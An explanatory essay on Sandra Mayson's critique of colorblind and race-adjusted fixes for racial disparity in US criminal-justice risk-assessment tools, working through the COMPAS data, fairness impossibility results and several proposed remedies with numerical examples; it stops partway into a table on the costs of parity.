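# Sandra Mayson's critique of colorblind and race-neutral fixes for algorithmic bias

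## Risk scores, base rates and the argument of the article

Courts, police departments and parole boards in the United States use risk-assessment tools, which are checklists or algorithms that estimate the chance of a future event, usually a new arrest. Parole boards have used them since the 1930s, and in the 2010s they spread quickly to bail hearings, policing, charging and sentencing. The tools convert facts about a person, such as age and past arrests, into a score or a label like "high risk," based on what happened to earlier people with similar records. The results tend to be worse for black defendants than for white ones, and since about 2014 lawyers, statisticians and civil rights groups have argued over how to correct this.

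Sandra Mayson is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who, according to Inquest's profile *Sandra Mayson*, began her career as a public defender in New Orleans. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, published in the Yale Law Journal in 2019, she argues that the popular remedies are at best inadequate. The article covers only classification by US criminal justice tools, meaning who gets which score or label. She leaves aside what judges then do with the label, though she grants that this may matter more than the algorithm does. She compares black and white defendants throughout but thinks most of the analysis applies to other groups.

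Mayson rejects three strategies. The first is to make the tool colorblind by withholding race from it and, in stricter versions, also withholding inputs that correlate with race, such as zip code or past arrests. The second, which she calls algorithmic affirmative action, is to adjust the tool until its flags or its errors fall equally on each racial group. The third is to give up algorithms altogether, but she points out that a judge without a tool still predicts, mostly from the same facts and with human prejudice added. She therefore expects unaided predictions to be no more equal and much harder to inspect, though she concedes that the evidence that algorithms are more accurate is "not watertight."

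Mayson's deeper objection concerns the target variable, the event a tool is designed to predict. If that event appears in the data more often for black people than for white people, she argues, changing the tool's inputs or outputs will only move the disparity, not remove it.

### The dispute over COMPAS

This problem became famous after the news organization ProPublica reported in May 2016 that a commercial tool called COMPAS was biased against black defendants. COMPAS, then made by Northpointe, rates people from 1 to 10. ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the tool mainly to decide on release before trial. It then matched the scores to criminal records over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the raw counts and treats any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS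 labels medium or high, as a flag.

The tool flagged 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who had no new arrest within two years and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who had none, for false-positive rates of 44.9% and 23.5%. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, it failed to flag 532 of 1,901 black defendants and 461 of 966 white defendants, for false-negative rates of 28.0% and 47.7%, so the disparities in both kinds of error favored white defendants.

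Northpointe replied, using the same data, that its tool was race neutral because about 60% of flagged defendants in both groups were arrested again. Mayson holds that both sides had their facts right but were using different measures of equality. She catalogs the measures that researchers have proposed, and ProPublica's counts are detailed enough to calculate most of them for COMPAS.

| Measure | What must be the same for each group | Black defendants | White defendants |
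|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | share of the whole group with a flag | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Predictive parity | share of flags that a new arrest follows | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Equal false-positive rates | share with a flag, among people with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Equal false-negative rates | share without a flag, among people with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Equal overall accuracy | share of the group that the tool classifies correctly | 63.8% | 67.0% |
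| Equal cost ratio | false positives for each false negative | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Another fairness metric is parity in the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who has a new arrest above a randomly chosen person who has none. It measures only ranking, so it doesn't determine where to set the cutoff for a flag. ProPublica found almost no difference by race on a closely related measure (62.3% for black and 62.5% for white defendants). Computer scientists call equal false-negative rates "equal opportunity" and equality in both false-positive and false-negative rates "equalized odds."

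Mayson distinguishes fairness measures that compare results from two measures of process: colorblindness and the single-threshold rule, under which people with the same estimated risk get the same classification whatever their race. The split follows a distinction in US law between disparate treatment, treating people differently because of race, and disparate impact, where a practice falls more heavily on one race. She also links process measures to the anticlassification reading of equality law, that the state should not sort people by race, and result measures to the antisubordination reading, that it should not keep disadvantaged groups down.

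Mayson treats predictive parity and "calibration within groups" as the same thing, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, distinguishes them. In her usage, a tool is calibrated if each score carries the same chance of a new arrest in both groups. Predictive parity requires the same chance in both groups for everyone above a cutoff, taken together. A calibrated tool can fail this second standard because, among people above the cutoff, one group may have more 9s and 10s and the other more 5s and 6s. COMPAS came close to meeting both standards. The gap between groups was wider among people below the cutoff, where 35% of black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest.

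Raising ProPublica's cutoff, which some critics considered too low, does not remove the racial disparity in wrongful flags. When ProPublica counted only the top label, "high," as a flag, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

### Two groups of ten

Mayson uses a hypothetical example of two groups of ten people, one gray and one black, to show why the gap in error rates is not unique to COMPAS. Two gray people and one black person will be arrested again within the year, so the base rates (the share of each group to whom the predicted event happens) are 20% for the gray group and 10% for the black group. The tool flags four gray people and two black people, including all three who will be arrested again.

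The tool satisfies predictive parity because half of its flags are correct in each group, two of four in the gray group and one of two in the black group. But its false-positive rates differ, as with COMPAS. It flags two of the eight gray people who will have no new arrest, or 25%, and one of the nine black people who will have none, or 11%. Overall, it flags 40% of the gray group and 20% of the black group.

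To equalize false-positive rates, the tool can flag more of the black group until 25% of its nine arrest-free members, or 2.25 people on average, are flagged. With the one correct flag, that makes 3.25 flags, of which only 31% are correct, compared with 50% in the gray group. A flag then indicates a different chance of arrest in each group. The flag rate in the black group is 32.5%, not the 30.3% in Mayson's table, which does not follow from her own figures. The error does not affect her argument.

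The tool can restore predictive parity by flagging three gray people instead of four, leaving out one of the two who will be arrested. One in three gray flags is then correct, close to the black group's 31%, and the false-positive rates remain equal. But the tool now misses half the new arrests in the gray group and none in the black group.

| Rule (gray / black) | Flags that are correct | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Flag rate |
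|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% / 50% | 25% / 11% | 0% / 0% | 40% / 20% |
| More flags in the black group | 50% / 31% | 25% / 25% | 0% / 0% | 40% / 32.5% |
| Then one correct flag fewer in the gray group | 33% / 31% | 25% / 25% | 50% / 0% | 30% / 32.5% |

Cleverer flagging would not escape this, and a line of algebra shows why. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of its flags that prove correct, and FPR and FNR for its false-positive and false-negative rates. In a group of N people, pN will have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags (1−FNR) × pN of them. It wrongly flags FPR × (1−p)N of the others. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is, by definition, (1−PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

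FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

Under the original rule, the false-positive rate is (0.2/0.8) × (0.5/0.5) × 1, or 25%, for the gray group and (0.1/0.9) × 1 × 1, or 11%, for the black group. The first repair raises the black group's middle term to 2.25, so its rate becomes 0.111 × 2.25, or 25%. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

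In ProPublica's data, the base rates are 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first term of the identity is 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. That difference alone would make the black false-positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio is 1.9. Most of the remaining difference arises because the tool flagged 72% of the black defendants who were later arrested, against 52% of the white defendants who were. Flags on black defendants were also slightly more accurate, which slightly narrows the gap. Unequal base rates therefore guarantee some gap in a tool with predictive parity, but they don't determine its size on their own.

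Chouldechova calculated that lowering the black false-positive rate to the white one, while holding the accuracy of flags equal at 59.1%, would raise the false-negative rate for black defendants from 28% to about 70%. At least for some uses, she was inclined to let the accuracy of flags differ by race and equalize both error rates instead.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores without a cutoff. Their three conditions are that scores match the real frequency of the event in each group, that people to whom the event happens have the same average score across groups, and that people to whom it does not happen also have the same average score across groups. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal, and it can come close to meeting all three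 only if one of those situations nearly holds. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to judges as well as software, which lends some support to Mayson's doubts about abandoning algorithms.

The results do not depend on ProPublica's data being free of errors. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year file, which inflated the overall rate of new arrests to 45.1%. Correcting the cutoff on screening dates lowers the rate to 36.2%. Error rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people who had a new arrest or only among people who did not. But putting the corrected rate into the identity, with ProPublica's overall error rates unchanged, lowers the share of flags that are correct from 61% to about 52%. The familiar figure of 60% in both groups is therefore probably too high, but the gap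 in error rates between the groups remains.

Mayson concludes from the proofs that "race neutrality is not attainable." That is true if neutrality means equality on every measure at once, but less clearly true for someone who cares about one measure and accepts inequality on the others. A lottery that flagged every third person would have equal flag rates, equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates, but it would be useless to a judge. Many compromises are possible between the lottery and the most accurate tool, and the mathematics does not determine which one to choose. Later work has not resolved the problem. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) found that equal opportunity, statistical parity and equalized odds were the most common measures in machine learning research, and that unequal base rates and conflicts between measures still limited where each is appropriate.

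### Prediction as a mirror

Mayson explains this by comparing prediction to a mirror held up to the past. A tool's designers look for the traits that went along with arrest in old records, and its predictions rest on the assumption that the same traits will go along with arrest in future unless someone intervenes. Where the records show more frequent arrests of black people, the traits that predict arrest will also be more common among black people, and an accurate tool will flag more of them. Her title adapts the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out." In her account, a judge's intuition also reflects the past, but less clearly than an algorithm does.

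Risk assessment tools predict arrests because the records they rely on contain arrests, not crimes. Most offenses never lead to an arrest, and some arrests are mistaken. Mayson cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 45.6% of violent offenses and 17.6% of property offenses by arrest in 2017. A racial gap in arrests can therefore have two different sources.

The first is distortion, a gap in the data that does not match the real rate of the event people care about. Policing can cause it, and so can victims in one community calling the police less often. Mayson's standard example is marijuana. Black and white Americans use it at about the same rate, but police arrest black users far more often. She also cites Justice Department investigations of police in New Orleans, Ferguson and Baltimore, which found racial disparities in arrests that crime rates alone could not explain.

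Distortion in arrest records is hard to detect with the measures used in the COMPAS dispute. Two groups of 1,000 people might each include 200 who commit an offense. If police arrest 100 of the offenders in one group and 50 in the other, the recorded base rates will be 10% and 5%, even though the groups offend at the same rate. A tool that fits those records accurately will rate the first group twice as risky on average. It could still pass a test of predictive parity, because that test compares the tool's flags with the same arrests. ProPublica's error rates have the same weakness, because its "false positives" include people who were flagged and did offend but were not caught. Chouldechova warned, when presenting her own findings, that tests of a tool's fairness may mislead if the chance of getting caught differs by race.

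The second source is a real difference in offending. Mayson is cautious about this explanation because of the long racist history of associating blackness with crime, and her examples involve several racial groups. Studies have found higher illicit drug use among white and Hispanic college students than among black and Asian ones. White men have committed most mass shootings of the past thirty years, and they commit a disproportionate share of high-stakes financial crime because they hold most of the senior jobs in finance. Firearm homicide rates have been higher in black communities than in white ones, by margins that vary from state to state. She attributes such differences to social and economic conditions, especially segregation and the withholding of resources and opportunity, and rejects the idea of an innate propensity.

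Mayson argues that if offending rates differ between racial groups in the data behind a tool, unequal predictions are unavoidable, and a tool altered to ignore the difference will miss more of the crimes committed in the group with the higher rate. Because most violent crime takes place within racial groups, the victims of those missed crimes would mostly belong to that group too. She does not assert that a real difference in offending explains the racial gap in any particular dataset. The researchers Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp have argued that it does for arrests for violence, but Mayson says she has "neither the data nor the expertise to judge."

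The two sources call for different responses. Distortion is a measurement fault that better data or a better target variable might correct, and where nothing corrects it, Mayson would have the system stop making the prediction. Where the difference is real, she wants the state to change how it responds to risk, with support rather than restraint as the default. The two sources are hard to tell apart. By her calculation from FBI and census figures, the national arrest rate for black people in 2017 was at least twice the white rate for every category of crime except drunk driving, liquor violations and drunkenness, and about seven times the white rate for murder and robbery. It is impossible to tell from arrest totals how much of any such gap comes from policing and how much from conduct, and Mayson accepts that in some cases nobody will be able to say.

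## Removing race and its proxies from the inputs

The most widely accepted remedy for racial disparity is to make the tool colorblind by excluding race, which Mayson calls an "almost-universal orthodoxy." In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), Yang and Dobbie found that all the commonly used tools they surveyed left out race and used criminal history. The public seems to prefer the same combination. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) summarizes an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which most lay participants wanted tools to ignore race, sex and age but keep criminal history.

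Mayson argues that withholding race can distort scores in a way that harms black defendants. She also argues that it cannot remove the racial gap in scores as long as the target variable correlates with race.

### Three arrests in New Orleans

Mayson illustrates the harm with an example from her time as a public defender in New Orleans, where police constantly arrested black men for trivial things. Three past arrests showed little about a black man except that he lived there, but they marked a white man as unusual because police hardly ever arrested white men. A colorblind tool gives both men the same score.

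Suppose 100 black men and 100 white men each have three past arrests, and 10 of the black men and 30 of the white men will go on to commit a serious crime. Without race as an input, the tool scores all 200 men at 20%, the average for the whole group. That is double the black men's risk and two-thirds of the white men's. A court that detained everyone above 15% would detain all 200, although the black men's actual risk is only 10%.

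The error also depends on each group's share of the pool. If heavy policing leaves 300 black men with three arrests each, compared with 100 white men, and the risks stay the same, the pooled score falls to 15%. Each black man's score is then 5 points too high and each white man's is 15 points too low, but the overestimate affects three times as many people.

Mayson cites studies by Richard Berk, Marie VanNostrand and others in which past misdemeanor convictions predicted a serious new arrest less well for people of color than for white people. Developers usually respond by dropping such inputs. VanNostrand, who has designed several pretrial checklists, told Mayson that she looks for risk factors that predict equally well across racial lines and discards the others. In 2018, Pennsylvania's sentencing commission replaced past arrests with past convictions in its planned tool because the predictive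 value of arrests differed so much by race, although the change made the model less accurate overall. *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* (2022) offers some support for that choice, citing research by Skeem and Lowenkamp that found past arrests problematic as an input but not convictions for violent crime.

Mayson worries that the lost accuracy may fall most heavily on communities of color. She would rather keep arrests as an input and have the tool weigh them differently by race, which a machine-learning program can do, unlike a simple checklist. In the example with 200 men, the score would correctly fall to 10% for the black men and rise to 30% for the white men.

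*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes two hypothetical defendants with the same criminal history, sex and age. A tool labels the black defendant "high risk" and the white defendant "low risk." The paper concludes that any test of whether similar people get similar predictions should ignore race. On Mayson's view, two men with the same record may not be similar, because the same arrests can be weaker evidence against one of them. But race lowers the black man's score in her example and raises it in the 2025 one, and a rule that lets a tool use race wherever it improves accuracy permits both.

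### When race would raise the score

Whether including race would lower black defendants' scores depends partly on the target variable. The New Orleans argument works if the tool predicts serious crime. If it predicts any new arrest, the same policing that led to a black man's three trivial arrests may well lead to a fourth. Suppose 60 of the 100 black men and 40 of the 100 white men will be arrested again. The colorblind tool scores them all at 50%, and adding race raises the black men's score to 60%. Mayson's case for using race therefore depends on a target variable that policing does not badly distort.

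Using race as an input would not necessarily lower black defendants' scores, even if each past arrest adds less to their risk. Suppose three arrests raise the risk from 20% to 30% for black defendants and from 5% to 25% for white defendants. Arrests are then less informative about black defendants, but a tool that uses race would still score them higher than a colorblind tool would, with or without the arrests. Mayson writes that using race would lower black defendants' average scores if race moderates the predictive value of the inputs. That follows only if the colorblind tool overestimates their risk on average.

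The COMPAS data show no sign of such an overestimate. New arrests were somewhat more common among black defendants both above and below ProPublica's cutoff. Some of this difference may arise because black defendants had higher scores within each band, but the pattern suggests that adding race would, if anything, raise their scores. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) tested whether risk scores fully account for racial differences in how soon people reoffend. Among people with low scores, an unexplained racial gap became detectable after about nine months and persisted within narrower score bands. This supports Mayson's premise that the same score can mean different things for different groups, but it does not show that colorblind scores are generally too high for black defendants.

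Yang and Dobbie tested this more directly with data from New York City. They analyzed 264,379 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a black or white man was free before trial, and predicted failure to appear in court, the only risk New York judges could lawfully consider when setting bail. Among men with the same age, charges, record and other inputs, black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss a court date, so using race raised their scores. If a court released the half of defendants with the lowest scores, 63.6% of those released would be black under the model with race and 69.5% under the model without it. Black defendants made up 76% of the sample, so colorblindness helped them considerably here.

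Mayson proposes letting race change the weight of each input, however, and that model only added a fixed amount for race. The same data contain a hint of her pattern. Each earlier failure to appear added 2.8 points to predicted risk when Yang and Dobbie estimated the weights from white defendants alone, and 2.4 points when they used everyone. They still expect that separate weights for each race would usually widen the gap in scores where black defendants have the higher recorded risk. A standard regression with separate weights gives each group an average score equal to its base rate, which here was 16% for black defendants and 10% for white defendants.

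Mayson also cites a 2018 study of college admissions by Jon Kleinberg and coauthors, in which using race improved the predicted grades of admitted students and could increase the share who were black. But according to Yang and Dobbie, the method achieves the desired racial mix by setting a different threshold for each group. Using race as an input would not produce that mix by itself.

### Why dropping proxies does not close the gap

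Mayson applies her mirror comparison to the choice of inputs. She argues that colorblindness is futile because, whichever inputs the designers keep, those that predict the target variable will also correlate with race. Her argument does not depend on whether race would raise or lower anyone's score.

In another invented example, there are 100 black people and 100 white people. People with a criminal record have a 50% chance of a new arrest and people without one have a 10% chance, whatever their race. Seventy-five of the black people and 25 of the white people have a record, so the base rates are 40% and 20%. Race adds no information once the tool uses the record, but the average scores are still 40% and 20%. If the designers remove the record, everyone scores 30%, which closes the gap but leaves the tool unable to distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

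Mayson accepts that excluding criminal history might greatly reduce both the racial gap in arrest predictions and their accuracy. Some readers may welcome a less accurate tool if it predicts something as racially skewed as "any arrest," but Mayson would rather stop making such predictions.

Her reasoning has a small gap, because an input can predict an event without correlating with race, even when the event does. If young people were more likely to be arrested and both racial groups had the same age profile, a tool that used only age would give the groups equal average scores and still sort people by risk within each group. But it is hard to find enough inputs like this. Yang and Dobbie tested eleven inputs in New York, including age, and every one correlated with race.

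An input can be both a proxy for race and a real predictor. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* cites research in which community disadvantage explained the correlation between race and adolescents' involvement in violence. A measure of neighborhood disadvantage could therefore predict violence for reasons other than race and still carry a racial gap into a colorblind tool. There is also no agreed test for which inputs to remove. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that programmers have no shared definition of a racial proxy, and that online purchases or location data may correlate with race more closely than zip code does.

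Hiding information works in some other fields. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (2023) describes a case in which removing gendered language from clinical notes reduced gender bias in medical classification without making it less accurate. The words presumably carried little information that the classifier needed, whereas criminal records carry a great deal of information about future arrests.

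The best evidence against a strict version of the futility argument comes from Skeem and Lowenkamp's *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism* (2020). Using a matched sample of 67,784 black and white people under federal supervision, they compared three strategies for reducing bias in algorithms that predict arrest for a violent crime. The resulting algorithms had almost identical AUCs, between 0.71 and 0.72, but the correlation between score and race ranged from 0.00 to 0.21. Removing that correlation therefore barely reduced ranking accuracy.

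The strategies involved a tradeoff, and each struck a different balance between equally accurate flags and equal false-positive rates. If base rates differ, scores with the same average in both groups cannot match the recorded risk in both. Mayson's claim that eliminating the disparity undermines the tool is therefore right about calibration but too strong about ranking. Skeem and Lowenkamp also suggested that a tool with access to race might come closer to equal error rates than a colorblind one.

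### Estimating with race, then neutralizing it

Yang and Dobbie propose using race to calculate the weights on the other inputs, but not to score individuals. Their method builds on work by the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor and is meant to address a side effect of colorblindness.

Yang and Dobbie illustrate the problem with 50 black and 50 white defendants. 80% of the black defendants and 20% of the white defendants will miss court, and 40 of the black defendants and 15 of the white defendants have a criminal record. A regression that includes race starts everyone at 3.8%, then adds 54.1 percentage points for a record and 33.0 for being black. Without race, the weight on a record rises to 70.7 points. They call the extra 16.6 points a proxy effect. A record now predicts missed court dates partly because it indicates that the person is probably black.

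The size of this effect follows from a standard formula:

weight without race = weight with race + (effect of race × how strongly the input indicates race)

Here, 73% of people with a record are black, compared with 22% of people without one. The extra weight is that difference, about 0.5, multiplied by the 33.0 points for race.

To remove it, Yang and Dobbie first estimate the model with race included, which keeps the weight on a record at 54.1 points. They then score each person using their own record but give everyone the same value for race, the population average. Since half the population is black, everyone receives half of the 33.0 points for race. A defendant without a record scores about 20% and one with a record about 74%, whatever their race.

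In a second version, they estimate the weights from white defendants only and apply those weights to everyone, because biased policing may have distorted white people's records less.

| Model in the hypothetical example | Average score, black defendants | Average score, white defendants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Race left out | 67% | 32% | 35 |
| Race included, then neutralized | 64% | 37% | 27 |
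| Weights from white defendants only | 53% | 20% | 33 |

Neutralizing race removes both its direct effect and the proxy effect. The remaining 27 points of the gap exist because more black defendants have a record. Yang and Dobbie do not consider this part unwarranted, since they define a prediction as race neutral once both effects are gone.

The improvement over leaving race out was small in New York. At a 50% release rate, neutralizing race raised the black share of those released from 69.5% to 70.4%, and the version with white defendants' weights raised it to 70.3%. The model with race had fallen about 12 points short of the black share of the sample. Leaving race out closed almost half of that shortfall, and more than five points remained after neutralizing race. At a 90% release rate, neutralizing race made almost no difference.

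Neutralizing race barely changed the share of released defendants who missed court, which rose from 8.38% to 8.40%. The share in the sample as a whole was 15%. Yang and Dobbie estimate that neutralizing race would have released 3,500 more black defendants over the five years. They appear to have applied the 0.92-point difference to all 379,048 cases with a bail hearing, although the court would release only half of those defendants. Applying it to half the cases gives an increase of about 1,700.

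Neither version solves the New Orleans problem. In the example with 100 black and 100 white men, neutralizing race would give everyone with three arrests a score of 20%, as the colorblind tool does, because the method guarantees that people who differ only in race get the same score. Using weights from white defendants would be worse, because it would score the black men at 30%, three times their actual risk. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that their methods do not correct for errors in criminal records or in the target variable, and that they know of no systematic way to do so.

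*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* raises a more basic objection, that race cannot be separated from its proxies because officials have used those proxies to decide people's race. Its example is Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant and US Army veteran. The courts considered his caste, ancestry and birthplace in deciding whether he was white and so eligible for citizenship. The objection casts doubt on whether any tool made by removing race and its proxies should be called colorblind, but it does not affect the arithmetic, which works with whatever racial categories the data contain.

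### When biased data favor the disadvantaged group

The title of Mayson's article suggests that prejudice in the data will reappear in the predictions. The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth (2020) showed in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom* that prejudice against a group can sometimes lead to predictions that favor that group, which they call bias reversal. Their main example is an algorithm that learns from police searches which pedestrians are likely to carry contraband.

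Suppose there are 100 black and 100 white pedestrians who look the same in the police data. In each group, 20 behave suspiciously. Six of those 20 carry contraband, as do four of the other 80. Officers notice the behavior but do not record it. Unbiased officers search only the 20 suspicious people in each group. Biased officers search the 20 suspicious white people but all 100 black people.

| What the algorithm predicts | Black pedestrians' score, unbiased officers | Black pedestrians' score, biased officers |
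|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people whom police searched | 30% | 10% |
| A search, using everyone | 20% | 100% |
| A search that finds contraband, using everyone | 6% | 10% |

In the first row, the officers' bias lowers black pedestrians' score because it adds many fruitless searches of them to the data. White pedestrians still score 30%. In the other two rows, the algorithm reproduces the bias, either because it predicts the officers' own decision or because it treats everyone they did not search as carrying nothing.

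Bias reversal requires that the data contain outcomes only for people whom the decision-maker selected, that the decision-maker apply a different threshold to the disfavored group, and that the decision-maker use relevant information missing from the data. The model also assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate, so it does not cover cases in which officers plant evidence.

Rambachan and Roth checked the result with data on New York's stop-and-frisk program from 2008 to 2013, which included more than 350,000 searches. They deleted some searches to simulate different levels of bias, varying the black share of the remaining searches from 80% to 95%. As the simulated bias grew, the algorithm trained only on searches placed fewer black pedestrians in the riskier half of its predictions, while the two alternative methods placed more there.

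Their main result assumes that the algorithm uses race. Without race, police bias can help or hurt black people, unless the other inputs reveal race almost perfectly. In the example with biased officers, a colorblind algorithm would pool 10 finds from 100 searches of black people with six finds from 20 searches of white people and score everyone at about 13%, so black pedestrians would lose part of the advantage that bias reversal had given them.

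Tools that predict arrest resemble the last row of the table, because they count offenders who escape arrest as people with no new arrest. Mayson's account therefore holds for these tools. Reversal is more likely for failure to appear before trial, because the data include this outcome only for people who were released. If judges hold black defendants to a stricter standard for release, the black defendants they release will be unusually reliable, and a tool trained on them will underestimate the risk for black defendants in general. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that their New York data have this limitation. If the judges were biased in this way, the 3.5-point difference by race is probably too small.

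## Adjusting scores and thresholds by race

Designers can also leave a tool's inputs alone and change its output, either by adjusting one racial group's scores or by giving each group its own cutoff for "high risk." Mayson calls this algorithmic affirmative action. Her objection to it depends on whether the gap in recorded base rates comes from distortion or from a real difference in offending.

### Choosing a better target

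Mayson accepts that an adjustment could cancel the distortion in arrest records if the size of the distortion were known, but it rarely is, because nobody can observe offending directly.

In the earlier example, the two groups had recorded base rates of 10% and 5% but offended at the same rate, so the right adjustment would equalize their average scores. If police had instead caught half the offenders in each group, the true rates would be 20% and 10%, and the same adjustment would hide a real difference.

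Mayson would therefore change the target variable from arrest to something closer to the harm that courts want to prevent, such as violent crime. She thinks the average arrest is for something too minor to be much evidence of danger, and that the racial skew in arrests makes them too prejudicial. She admits that "violent crime" is vague, since it might or might not include burglary, a bar fight or drunk driving, and that financial crime may deserve equal concern.

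A better target can help a great deal, as an example from medicine shows. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) trained models of diabetes risk on a US health survey. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk for every group, especially for black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may have less access to doctors. Adding the results of a blood test that everyone in the survey took largely solved the problem. Criminal justice has no equivalent test for crimes that the police never discover.

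A narrower target, such as arrests for violent crime, also has drawbacks. Violent crime is rare and therefore hard to predict, and Pennsylvania's sentencing commission concluded that it could not do so accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores. Arrests for violence may also be distorted, for example if white communities report domestic violence less often. Mayson argues that the state should stop predicting where no sound target exists, and that a risk nobody can measure without racial distortion cannot justify coercion. Her argument applies equally to a judge's unaided guess, so it would limit detention itself as well as the use of software.

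### Two cutoffs for the same risk

If offending rates really differ by race, equalizing error rates usually requires a different cutoff for each race. In Mayson's example, a tool labels white defendants high risk at a 15% chance of a new arrest and black defendants only at 25%. Someone with a 20% chance is then labeled high risk if white but not if black.

An invented example illustrates the effect of such cutoffs. Of 100 white defendants, 70 have a 10% risk of a new arrest, 20 have a 20% risk and 10 have a 30% risk. Of 100 black defendants, 30 have a 10% risk, 40 have a 20% risk and 30 have a 30% risk. The base rates are therefore 14% for white defendants and 20% for black defendants.

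| Group and cutoff | Share flagged | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Flags that a new arrest follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, 15% | 30% | 27% | 50% | 23% |
| Black, 15% | 70% | 66% | 15% | 24% |
| Black, 25% | 30% | 26% | 55% | 30% |

Raising the black group's cutoff to 25% brings both of its error rates close to the white group's. This removes the flag from 40 black defendants with a 20% risk, eight of whom will be arrested again, while the 20 white defendants with the same risk stay flagged.

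Mayson thinks this defeats the purpose of a risk score. She argues that equality means treating like cases alike, so it requires a view of what makes two cases alike. In hiring, that might be skill and experience, but for a risk score it can only be risk, because the score's only function is to convey risk. Equalizing error rates instead compares black and white people who will have the same outcome. But nobody knows the outcomes when the tool produces the score, and nobody could know them if chance plays any part in people's lives. She calls the idea that outcomes are the proper basis for prediction "nonsensical."

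Mayson's point about unknown outcomes proves less than she suggests. The error rates in the table can be calculated from the risk levels alone, without knowing who will be arrested. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved that, among rules that equalize false-positive rates and detain a given number of people, the one that prevents the most violent crime sets a separate risk cutoff for each group. This rule needs only each person's race and estimated risk, which are available at the time. It is therefore a coherent policy, although it breaks the single-threshold rule. The objection to it rests on Mayson's other premise, that only risk may determine who gets the label.

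### Counting the errors

Mayson also objects on practical grounds that equal error rates may not reduce the burden on black communities. The appendix to her article illustrates this with data from a study by Richard Berk, in which 140 of every 1,000 black juveniles and 40 of every 1,000 white juveniles had a new arrest for a violent crime. She supposes that a tool has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 80% in both groups.

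| Per 1,000 juveniles | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| New arrests | 140 | 40 |
| False positives (10% of those with no new arrest) | 86 | 96 |
| False negatives (80% of those with a new arrest) | 112 | 32 |
| Total errors | 198 | 128 |
| Crimes averted | 28 | 8 |
| Net cost (errors minus crimes averted) | 170 | 120 |

The tool makes more errors for the black group because that group has more arrests to miss. Mayson counts the missed crimes as a burden on black communities because she assumes that the arrests reflect real crimes and that victims and offenders are of the same race.

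In a second example, she sets the false-positive rate at 40% and the false-negative rate at 10%. The net cost per 1,000 is then lower for black juveniles (232) than for white juveniles (352). But if the system contains twice as many black juveniles as white ones, the total for black juveniles is 464, again the higher figure.

These calculations show that equal error rates can coexist with unequal burdens. Mayson does not calculate how an unadjusted tool would have affected the same juveniles, so the calculations do not show that equalizing the rates makes the burdens worse. The base rates come from real data, but the error rates are assumptions.

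The result also depends on giving both kinds of error the same weight. If a false positive counts eight times as much as a false negative, each group has 800 weighted errors per 1,000. At any higher weight, the white group has more. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. His maxim would put the weight at ten, though he was writing about conviction, not detention or supervision.

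Mayson's ranking also depends on the choice of baseline. If nobody made predictions, all the new arrests would still happen, so the tool does not cause the ones it misses. Compared with making no predictions, the tool adds 86 false positives and averts 28 crimes in the black group, and adds 96 false positives and averts eight crimes in the white group. If false positives and averted crimes are weighted equally, the net harm is 58 for the black group and 88 for the white group, which reverses her ranking.

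Mayson quotes other results from Berk's study that allow a rough comparison with an unadjusted tool. Berk's version without fairness constraints flagged 33% of black juveniles and had a 28% false-positive rate for them, which implies about 240 false positives and 50 false negatives per 1,000 black juveniles. A version with statistical parity had a 4% false-positive rate and a 50% false-negative rate for the same group, or about 34 false positives and 70 false negatives per 1,000. Total errors fell from about 290 to 104. This shows that an adjusted tool can make fewer errors about black juveniles, but it doesn't isolate the effect of parity, because the second version also flagged far fewer people overall.

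### What parity costs

The best-known estimate of the harm to public safety is also from 2017. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that detaining someone has a fixed cost, c, and a benefit equal to that person's risk of violent crime, p. Detention is then worthwhile only if p is at least c, whatever the person's race, so the best rule without a fairness constraint is a single cutoff at c.

They tested this on 3,377 of the Broward County defendants in ProPublica's data, using a new model that predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years. A single cutoff set to detain 30% of all defendants would have detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. They then required different kinds of parity while keeping the overall detention rate at 30%.

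| Requirement | Increase in violent crime | Detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
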